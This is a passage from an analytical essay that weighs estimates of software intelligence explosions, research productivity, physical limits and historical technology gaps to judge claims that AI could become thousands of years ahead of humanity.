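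The estimate near zero comes from the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu knew only that OpenAI had reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs whose effects they want to compare, is constant in their data. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. However, they also point out that the size of training runs makes a large difference to the result, which it should not do if the basic version is right.

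The question is partly whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. If AIs could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation methods are plausible. But a single improvement of this kind would only postpone the shortage, so the AIs would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to avoid it permanently.

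More efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but that might not let a company run more experiments. If the company used every gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, and useful experiments had to grow along with the model, the same chips would still support only as many experiments as before. A company could run more experiments if it instead used the gains to run AIs of the same ability on less compute, but its intelligence explosion would then produce more AI researchers rather than better ones.

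Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, in which σ is exactly 1. In this case, *r* is multiplied by labour's share of research effort. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts labour's share at 41%. A broader calculation gives about 25%, and they use a third. This lowers their central estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6 and the top of the interval for language models from 3.21 to 1.07, which makes an explosion very unlikely.

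A shortage of computing power could still leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a version of the model in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would then make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power have equal weight and λ is 1, the maximum speed-up is

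2^(σ/(1−σ)).

This is 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if σ is 0.83 and 512 if σ is 0.9. A modest error in σ can therefore change the answer from a doubling of the pace to a several-hundredfold increase. With only 27 observations and two contradictory estimates, nobody can yet say which estimate is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. This would be expensive, but it would measure the effect much more directly.

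### How large a software explosion could be

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of a software explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation draws thousands of combinations of values for uncertain quantities, including the initial speed-up from automation, the remaining room for improvement and *r*. They think there is about a 60% chance that AIs would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, when both better software and more computing power contributed.

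These forecasts are dramatic by normal standards. In three recent years, AI systems went from barely being able to write a working program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. But even the less likely outcome is about ten years of AI progress, far less than thousands of years.

How much further software can improve is the most speculative part of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, that would be 7.5 to 20 years of progress. They based the range partly on people's estimates of how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a later discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that very dramatic explosions deserved a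 higher probability.

A wider range would somewhat affect the forecasts of ten years or more, but not the claim of 20,000 years. The top of the range is 16 factors of ten, and 20,000 years of software progress at today's pace would require about 16,000 factors of ten.

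## How much technology extra research effort buys

AIs that improved themselves could give every science far more researchers than it has now. To estimate how many years of progress their work would amount to, we need to know how much technology an extra year of research produces. Most of the evidence comes from human research since about 1930.

### Chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity stays constant if the same number of people keep producing the same percentage improvement every year. The paper found that it had fallen sharply in nearly every case examined. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so equipment spending counts as extra researchers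 too.

Their best-known case is computer chips, where they found the 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. As effort rose, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year.

The newsletter What's New Under the Sun points out that crops are easier to compare over time than most products, because an ear of corn is much the same as it was fifty years ago. Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. In one set of estimates from the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), research productivity for corn fell by 5% or 9% a year, depending on whether research on crop protection is included. But for cotton it rose by about 2% a year when that research was included.

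In medicine, the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, although drug companies' research effort had grown ninefold by 2014. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a total decline of a factor of five. Cancer research suggests that progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Bloom and colleagues measured its productivity by comparing years of life saved with the number of publications, and found that it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling.

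For the American economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has grown about 20-fold since 1930, while productivity has grown at a roughly constant rate. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, these figures give a β of 3.1. Other ways of adjusting for wages give 2.5 and 2.6. With a β of 3, each time productivity doubles, a further 1% gain takes eight times as much research.

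β is only about 0.2 for chips, but chips improve so quickly that research effort still has to grow by about 7% a year (0.2 × 35%) to maintain the pace. An economy with a β of 3 and productivity growth of 1% needs effort to grow by only 3% a year.

Not everyone agrees that these figures show ideas getting harder to find. An essay published by the OECD cites American agricultural research, which stayed at about the same level from 1980 to 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields went from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, that gain shrank from 1.5% a year to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, while their critics would say that constant effort kept producing constant gains.

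*Draft for comment*, a post on the same debate, argues that people outside academic economics have misread the paper, and that ideas becoming harder to find doesn't imply stagnation. The second claim is right as long as research effort keeps growing.

### Twenty thousand years of work, or of progress

The calculations below, which don't come from any source, use the economy-wide estimate to compare two meanings of "20,000 years". They use the same growth equation as for AI software, with λ = 1, β = 3 and current productivity growth of 1% a year.

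Suppose that AIs do 20,000 years' worth of the world's research at its present scale, which is about 240 billion researcher-years. If productivity today is 1, its later level *A* is given by

*A*³ = 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 20,000 = 601,

so productivity rises about 8.4-fold. At 1% a year, the world would get there in some 213 years.

Suppose instead that productivity keeps growing by 1% a year for 20,000 years. Research effort would have to grow by 3% a year to offset the rising difficulty, and would end up about 10^261 times as large as today's. At 4% a year, which is close to its actual growth since 1930, it would end up about 10^347 times as large.

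The results differ so much because the first calculation holds effort constant and lets yearly progress shrink, while the second holds progress constant, which takes more work each year. Over 20,000 years, the work required each year compounds to more than any workforce could supply.

| Years of progress at today's pace | Years of research needed at today's scale |
|---|---|
| 50 | 116 |
| 100 | 640 |
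| 200 | 13,400 |
| 300 | 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 360 trillion |
| 20,000 | 10^262 |

After the first century or so, each additional 77 years of progress multiplies the total work required by ten. An AI could therefore do everything Harris described and still leave the world far short of Kurzweil's forecast.

The corn example suggests a more generous way of counting. A year of progress could mean a fixed productivity gain of 1% of the 2026 level, instead of 1% of the level at the time. The 8.4-fold rise then counts as 744 years of progress instead of 213. Twenty thousand years of progress means a 201-fold rise, which would take about 270 million years of research at today's scale. A workforce of 20 million AI researchers that grew tenfold a year could do that research in just under nine years, if growth lasted that long and research needed only labour.

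Kurzweil's unit, a year of progress at the rate of 2000, can be counted either way. His forecast has no realistic chance of coming true on one reading and is very optimistic on the other. Cotra's version is easier to satisfy than either reading of Kurzweil's. Average income has risen very roughly fiftyfold since people lived by hunting and gathering, equivalent to about 390 years of growth at 1% a year.

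The estimate of β comes from a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold, and nobody knows whether it would hold after a millionfold increase. AIs might open up new fields in which discoveries come easily for a while, as seems to have happened in cancer research before the mid-1980s. However, the economy-wide β is still about 3, even though it already reflects the opening of several such fields, including antibiotics, computing and genetic engineering.

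### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains the most careful argument for a large but limited speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. Each year, running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate.

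While AI does only a small part of the world's research, its growth hardly changes the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and possibly much sooner. The decade of rapid progress they describe begins soon after that point, not in 2025.

They then work out how much research a century of progress would need, defining it as the progress the world would make in a hundred years if human research kept growing by 4% a year. In their model, that growth raises productivity by 1.25% a year. They allow for duplicated work by setting λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers count as only about thirty times as much research. This lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4, because they now attribute some of the decline in research productivity to duplication instead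 of harder problems.

With those values, making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed as ideas get harder to find. After ten years it has grown

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620-fold.

If it grows at a constant rate with no initial jump, it has to roughly double every year.

AI would supply far more than this even if its progress slowed down. In their conservative scenario, training runs can't get any larger and AI doesn't accelerate AI research. Each year, the computing power for running models only doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. Under their equation, that growth would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

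The estimate of duplicated work may be too high for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from a fall in average ability as the profession grows. Copying an AI would avoid that fall.

The next table applies the same equation and values to several growth rates. The results come from solving the equation in continuous time, with effort growing at a steady rate. For the conservative scenario, this method gives slightly fewer years than the paper does.

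| Growth in research effort over ten years | Years of progress in those ten years |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 81 |
| 10 million-fold (the conservative scenario) | 280 |
| 100 trillion-fold (the aggressive scenario) | 660 |
| 10^20-fold | About 1,000 |
| 10^352-fold | 20,000 |

The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one but produces only 2.4 times as much progress. The model therefore strongly supports a century of progress in a decade, but gives almost no support for 20,000 years of progress. Compressing research into a short time also wastes some of it, because many researchers working at once duplicate one another's discoveries. If AIs did 20,000 years of today's research in a single year, this duplication would reduce the progress from 213 years to about 131.

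MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade "may well be an understatement". If it is, they suggest comparing the coming decade with the last thousand years, which brought the printing press, calculus, the steam engine, the theory of evolution and the scientific method. A thousand years of progress would be ten times their main forecast, but still well short of tens of thousands of years.

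Amodei reached a similar figure for biology by a different route. In an October 2024 essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, and called the result the "compressed 21st century". That is a speed-up of about tenfold, though his ranges allow anything from fivefold to twentyfold. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, his hopes for the century include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

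Amodei looked at how biologists make their biggest advances instead of fitting an equation to productivity. He thinks a large share of progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, that make many other experiments possible. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which he takes as a sign that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general tool for editing genes. If the delay was due to the lack of a clever idea, a large population of very able AIs could have come up with it sooner.

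This is a good reason to expect biology to speed up, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten. A researcher who makes several major discoveries may also have had a better laboratory, more money and first choice of students. Amodei wrote that he was open to even faster progress, of 1,000 years in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. So he is less worried about running out of discoveries than about how much can happen in a single year.

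### What more thinking can't speed up

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argued that a superintelligence could read everything biologists have written about cells and still not know how to stop them ageing, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody would have to run experiments, and the cells would take as long to divide as they do now.

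MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and manual work would hold AI back. Labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development, according to the US National Science Foundation, so they give thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%. If physical inputs don't grow at all, reaching ten times today's pace takes 3.7 times as much thinking as it would without this weighting, and to maintain that pace, thinking must grow 43% faster. They round up generously and assume that a century of progress in a decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort. Their conservative scenario provides a thousand times more than that. Even with the 70% weight, it would produce about 170 years of progress in the decade.

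The formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. It sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, at exactly 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed set of laboratories limits what thinking can achieve. The next table, calculated for this report, shows that limit for unlimited free AI thinking. It uses the same 70% weight and values of λ and β, and holds laboratories, equipment and manual work at today's level.

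| σ | Largest possible rise in research effort | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.9 | 51,000-fold | 231 |
| 0.8 | 123-fold | 83 |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 18 |

A century of progress in a decade is therefore easy if σ is 0.9, but out of reach if σ is 0.8 unless the physical inputs also grow. The evidence on AI research isn't precise enough to distinguish even between values much further apart than these, and σ probably differs among the other sciences. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the argument for such fast progress, and adding more AIs doesn't resolve it.

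The economist Philip Trammell raised a related problem, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe in a footnote. A growing AI workforce would do the tasks that are easy to divide first. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to divide, until almost nothing was left except waiting for experiments that had to follow one another. In an equation that represents this, the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort:

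speed-up = 1 + 0.75 × ln(increase in research effort).

On this assumption, a ten-millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only 13 times as fast, even if ideas never got harder to find. A hundred-trillionfold increase would make it 25 times as fast. Twenty thousand years of progress in a decade would require a 2,000-fold speed-up, which would take about 10^1,157 times as much research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a tenfold speed-up no longer looks certain once they account for ideas getting harder to find.

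The logarithmic equation is only one way to describe work that has to happen in order, and nobody has fitted it to the history of science. Unlike the first equation, though, it reflects delays that extra researchers can't remove. If a discovery takes ten month-long experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least ten months however many researchers work on it.

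Researchers can sometimes shorten the sequence by running every plausible version of the next experiment at the same time. With three possible results at each stage, finishing all ten stages in a month requires 3⁹ = 19,683 versions of the last experiment alone. That might be affordable for tests on cells in tiny wells, but not for jet engines or satellites. Better judgement would help more, because an AI that could rule out two of the three results in advance would need only one version at each stage.

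Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more research would bring proportionally more progress, even without these delays. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously while progress has not. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also argue that people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to rearrange entire buildings around it.

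The second objection matters a lot for economic growth, but less for claims about being ahead in technology if a working device is enough to count. The first objection is more serious. An AI that was mainly good at producing publishable papers could add to the backlog of research waiting to be checked and absorbed, while one that could also check results, find errors and combine scattered findings into a theory would help reduce it.

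### Simulations, better experiments and robots

One reply to Kelly is that AIs could replace many experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to work in parts of synthetic biology, materials science and robotics, and in the study of how drugs move through the body. Against this, Kelly argued in a 2017 article for *Wired* that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that people have to check in real time whether the omission matters.

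DeepMind's AlphaFold supports both sides. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or about 12 years of all the world's research. But biology did not advance by 12 years. Nobody would have spent that much effort on those structures, and a predicted structure is only an early step towards a drug. AlphaFold also learned from structures that experimenters had spent half a century collecting, so fields without such a collection can't copy its success so easily.

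AIs could also get more out of each experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if laboratories became the main constraint, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AIs could reanalyse old data too. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds in human trials and better selection raises that to five in ten, the same number of trials produces five times as many drugs. The gain in this example can't exceed tenfold, because at that point every candidate would succeed.

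The most direct reply is to build more laboratories and have robots run them. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots could mix and heat powders continuously, but the interpretation of the results was unreliable.

Robots could also enlarge industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but expect AI to solve most of that problem. In one example, a $100,000 robot works around the clock and replaces five employees who earn $50,000 each. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. In another, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and spend three-quarters of their time doing so, which doubles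 their number about every two and a half years. They note that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and working limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week, so physics allows much faster growth.

If the physical inputs to research doubled every two and a half years, they would grow 16-fold in a decade. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited thinking, this growth would raise the decade's progress from 18 years' worth to about 42. Building robots and laboratories would then do more for science than improving the AIs further. Humans would still have to build the first generation of robots, and the mines, power stations and permits the factories need would also take time.

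### Mathematics, drugs and particle physics

Mathematics has almost none of these delays, because a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. Chan and colleagues point out that AI also improves faster in fields with such quick feedback, because a model can make its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. They say feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive, so AI may be less skilled there and have fewer chances to use its skill.

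A new drug typically takes more than ten years to develop, including six or seven years of human trials. If AI could do all the work before the trials instantly, patients would get each drug perhaps four or five years earlier. Many more drugs could go through trials at the same time, given enough patients and doctors. But if the design of a second drug depends on the results of the first drug's trials, only the first set of trials and part of the second would fit in a decade.

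Covid vaccines show how much of this time is avoidable. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time in between, so designing the vaccine faster would have made little difference. Trials took months instead of years because governments paid for manufacturing in advance and the virus was infecting so many people that results came quickly. Even then, MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the regulator held a key meeting about Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, partly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

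Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that better drugs would get through trials faster. The statistics support him, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But a larger effect can't shorten every trial. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia 15 years after people take it requires either a 15-year trial or an earlier sign that reliably predicts dementia, and researchers have to validate that sign on people who have already aged.

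Particle physics has the longest waits for experimental tests. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which was approved in 1994 and first switched on in 2008. Better theorists could not have shortened those 48 years by much, since the prediction was already correct. The collider's proposed successor needs a 91-kilometre tunnel and would not start running before the 2040s on current plans. AIs could find unexpected patterns in existing data or invent a smaller accelerator, and robots could dig the tunnel faster. But until a new machine exists, the AIs could not know which of their theories about higher energies was true.

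MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields don't determine the overall rate of progress, because that rate is an average across fields. If the fields that AI speeds up easily make up a fifth of all progress and become 50 times faster, the average speed-up is more than tenfold even if everything else continues as before. By that measure, the world would get a century of progress in a decade even if medicine, energy and transport advanced no faster than they do now, which is surely not what most people understand by the phrase.

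The average may also fall as the fast fields advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that an industry can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, because people don't keep buying more of what it makes. Farming once employed a large share of American workers and now produces less than 1% of the country's output. If the same happened to the fields that AI speeds up most, overall progress would come to depend on slower work, such as clinical trials and construction.

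## How much science and technology is left to discover

An AI can be 20,000 years ahead of people in technology only if at least 20,000 years' worth of inventions remain to be made. Inventions run out at technological maturity, the point at which nearly every capability that physics permits has been developed.

### How a ceiling limits the lead

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, suggests that people would eventually reach technological maturity. His "technological completion conjecture" is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research doesn't effectively stop. He argues that the order of discovery makes little difference to the outcome, because even if nobody funds a field, better instruments and knowledge from other fields keep making progress in it easier until a tiny effort is enough.

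Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or if people never develop a technology that they could have developed.

If the conjecture is true, it limits how far ahead AI can get. Suppose AI reaches maturity in 2050 and people without AI would have reached it in 3000. The AI is then 950 years ahead, and becoming more intelligent can't increase that lead, because nothing important is left to invent.

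Bostrom doubts that technology will level off soon. He argues that a long series of difficult but feasible steps would only delay people. A technology would stop them for good only if it were so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Such obstacles would also have to block every route to a radically different human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. This is a good argument that the limit of technology is far beyond what we have now. It doesn't show how many years away that limit is, though Bostrom asks sceptics whether they think these technologies would still be missing in 10,000 years.

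### Distances to the physical limits

For a few technologies, physics sets a limit that we can compare with present performance. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit.

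Energy supply is even further from its limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 billion billion joules a year, or about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives out about 19 trillion times as much.

The table converts these ratios into years at recent rates of improvement. The conversions are new calculations.

| Quantity | Room for improvement | Time needed at a recent rate |
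|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of logic gates, up to Landauer's limit | 35,000 to 35 million times | 41 to 68 years, doubling every 2.7 years |
| Energy use, up to the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion times | About 1,350 years, growing 2.3% a year |
| Life expectancy, from 79 to 1,000 years | 13 times | About 10,000 years, gaining a month a year |

The last row uses Bostrom's estimate that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about 1,000 years on average, and the gains in American life expectancy since 2000. It shows that a large ratio need not mean many years of progress. Chips have improved by a steady percentage, so they could improve by a factor of millions within a lifetime, while medicine would need 10,000 years at that rate of gain to improve life expectancy by a factor of 13. The row isn't a forecast, since a treatment for ageing would presumably not extend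 life by a small, steady amount each year.

Engineers may not get close to some of these limits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible conventional chip would be only about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, because reliable switching and moving data through wires both take more than the minimum energy. That leaves about 21 years of progress at the recent pace. The 2016 paper *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes a way round Landauer's limit called reversible computing, in which a machine erases nothing, so its inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs. No known law of classical physics sets a minimum energy for such a machine, but it would need very different hardware.

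Even under the most generous limits on computing, computing power could not keep growing at its past pace for thousands of years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated in 2004 that Moore's law could last at most about 600 years for any civilisation. In *The future of growth*, Vinding adds that such limits rest on assumptions unlikely to hold in practice, such as expansion at the speed of light.

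Materials also have some room to improve. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is roughly 16 times as strong as the best commercial carbon fibre, although nobody can yet make large objects with that strength.

### Drexler's atom-by-atom manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a technology that could make many of the other advances possible. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that tiny machines could build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. He calculated that a one-kilogram factory could make its own weight in products in about an hour.

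A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so to make a kilogram in an hour, Drexler's factory would have to place 1.4 × 10²² atoms every second. If each mechanical arm placed a million a second, the factory would need 14 million billion arms. In 1989, researchers at IBM took about 22 hours to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The factory would be about 3 × 10²⁵ times faster.

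The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such arms could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins to order without such fingers. When the two debated again in 2003, Smalley said that the machinery of cells works in water, where it can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines, unlike cells, would hold molecules in place mechanically in a dry environment.

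In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of factories like those Drexler proposed, and called for experiments. Researchers have since built simple molecular machines and positioned many more single atoms, but no such factory exists. Smalley's objections are stronger against a machine that could build almost anything than against one that makes a limited range of products, since bacteria already do the latter and can copy themselves in 20 minutes.

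If Drexler was right, a very large number of inventions remain, but an AI might make a large share of them quickly once it had the first factory. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical limits will eventually cap the speed of automated production, but that smaller objects are faster to build.

### Karnofsky's limit on growth

The best-known argument that the present pace can't last comes from Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would be

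1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. By a high estimate, our galaxy contains 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could get far beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Every atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

If AI sped up economic growth, the economy would still reach the limit, only sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

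The same argument applies to technology if a year of progress means a fixed percentage gain. At 1% a year, the rate of productivity growth assumed earlier, output per atom would equal that of today's entire economy after about 16,000 years, even with no growth in the workforce. Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress, counted this way, would take output far beyond that level.

An obvious reply is that value can grow without more matter. People may pay more for a better song, though it contains no more atoms. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *This Can't Go On* similarly found the connection between economic output and atoms unclear.

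Karnofsky answered in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by imagining a year in which every second is worth as much to one person as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2% annual growth would still reach that total value in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better. Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he is surely right that there is no reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last that long.

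Energy would run out even sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. The limit would actually come before the second date, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of its stars by then. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* also considers growth of 15% a year, which it attributes to AI infrastructure. At that rate, energy use would take about 60 years to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 200 years to match the Sun's whole output.

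### Running out of growth and running out of knowledge

Exponential growth could end long before discovery does. Karnofsky's argument doesn't rule out 20,000 years of equal gains that don't compound, which would raise productivity only 201-fold.

Mathematics has infinitely many theorems left to discover, though most would interest nobody. Chemists often estimate that about 10⁶⁰ molecules the size of a typical drug are possible. A computer that had examined a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Most of the possible molecules would be useless, but nobody knows how many would be useful.

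Technology could also keep advancing after fundamental science is complete. Physicists have known the basic equations behind ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, and chemists are still discovering useful molecules.

This distinction greatly weakens the science writer John Horgan's pessimism, at least as an argument about technology. In *The End of Science* (1996), he claimed that the era of great discoveries, such as evolution, quantum mechanics and the structure of DNA, was ending. But in *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, a defense of the book in Scientific American, he grants that researchers still have "many marvels to discover". An AI could therefore build a long lead in applied science even if Horgan were right about fundamental science.

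Many scientists rejected Horgan's claim. The physicist Philip Anderson called it "Horganism" and feared that such pessimism would be self-fulfilling. Murray Gell-Mann, quoted in Horgan's *Murray Gell-Mann and “The End of Science”* (2026), called it a "ridiculous theory that science is mined out". Why Evolution Is True's *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021) lists later discoveries, including dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson. Of these, only dark energy, discovered in 1998, is a strong counterexample. Astronomers had evidence of dark matter decades before Horgan's book, and the discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed a theory from 1964.

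Horgan also won a $1,000 bet, made in 2002, that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, as he recounts in *The End of Physics?*. The result shows that progress was slow, which could mean that little is left to find or that the remaining problems are hard. In a 2018 review of his book on her blog, Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder accepts that her field is in trouble but maintains that there is more to discover. Horgan says in *My Doubts about The End of Science* that studying quantum mechanics made him less sure, but in February 2026 he wrote that his book "wasn't gloomy enough".

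In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astrophysicist Robin Corbet gives a better reason to expect a low ceiling on technology. Corbet accepts that physicists have a lot to learn about dark matter, dark energy and gravity, but doubts that the answers would be as useful as electromagnetism was. If dark matter consists of particles that hardly interact with anything, for example, it is hard to see what anyone could build with them.

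Corbet also argues from the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilisations. If our galaxy contains a modest number of them, and most are much older than ours, some should have built enormous structures around their stars or sent self-copying probes across the galaxy, but we see no sign of either. He suggests that technology levels off before these projects become possible, with no further leap as large as electricity, or that no civilisation has a good enough reason to attempt them.

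Corbet's argument is weakest in assuming that other civilisations exist. If we are alone in the galaxy, its silence is not evidence about the limits of technology. A civilisation's lack of interest in a technology also wouldn't show that the technology was impossible. Even if Corbet is right that there is a ceiling, it may be far enough above our present level for AI to be centuries ahead of us.

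### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

AI might stop improving long before discovering everything. Ord lists six ceilings and complains that people sometimes discuss only the first. He doesn't convert them into years, so the last column is inferred from his descriptions.

| Ceiling | Why it might stop AI | What it would mean for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything | Only nature and the time experiments take limit the lead |
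| Intelligence per unit of resources | Our solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | The lead could be huge, but the last part might take many thousands of years |
| The type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limit | Growth pauses until someone builds another kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far from the best possible mind | Growth pauses until someone finds a better design |
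| Training data | People have never written down much of what they know | The lead is long in some subjects and short or absent in others |
| Weaknesses of the first AI | An early flaw may prevent later improvements | The lead could be small, and a different AI might overtake it |

The fifth ceiling might remain even with unlimited computing power. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that AI may stop improving at tasks without such a check.

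*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that constraints on power, cooling and data-centre construction may hold back the most capable AI systems well before computing reaches any fundamental limit. These constraints would delay AI without reducing what it could eventually achieve.

An AI that stopped becoming more intelligent could still go on making discoveries. If it made progress 50 times as fast as people would have, it would gain 49 years on them every year. After about 204 years it would be 10,000 years ahead, provided there was enough left to discover. So Ord's ceilings mainly limit how quickly a lead can grow, and its maximum size depends on how many inventions are possible.

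### What past gaps in technology amounted to

Past wars give some idea of what a long technological lead would be like. An infantryman in 1800 could fire about three musket shots a minute and was unlikely to hit anyone more than 100 metres away. The Maxim gun, invented in 1884, fired about 600 rounds a minute. At the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Many of the Sudanese had rifles, which were only decades behind the Anglo-Egyptian weapons.

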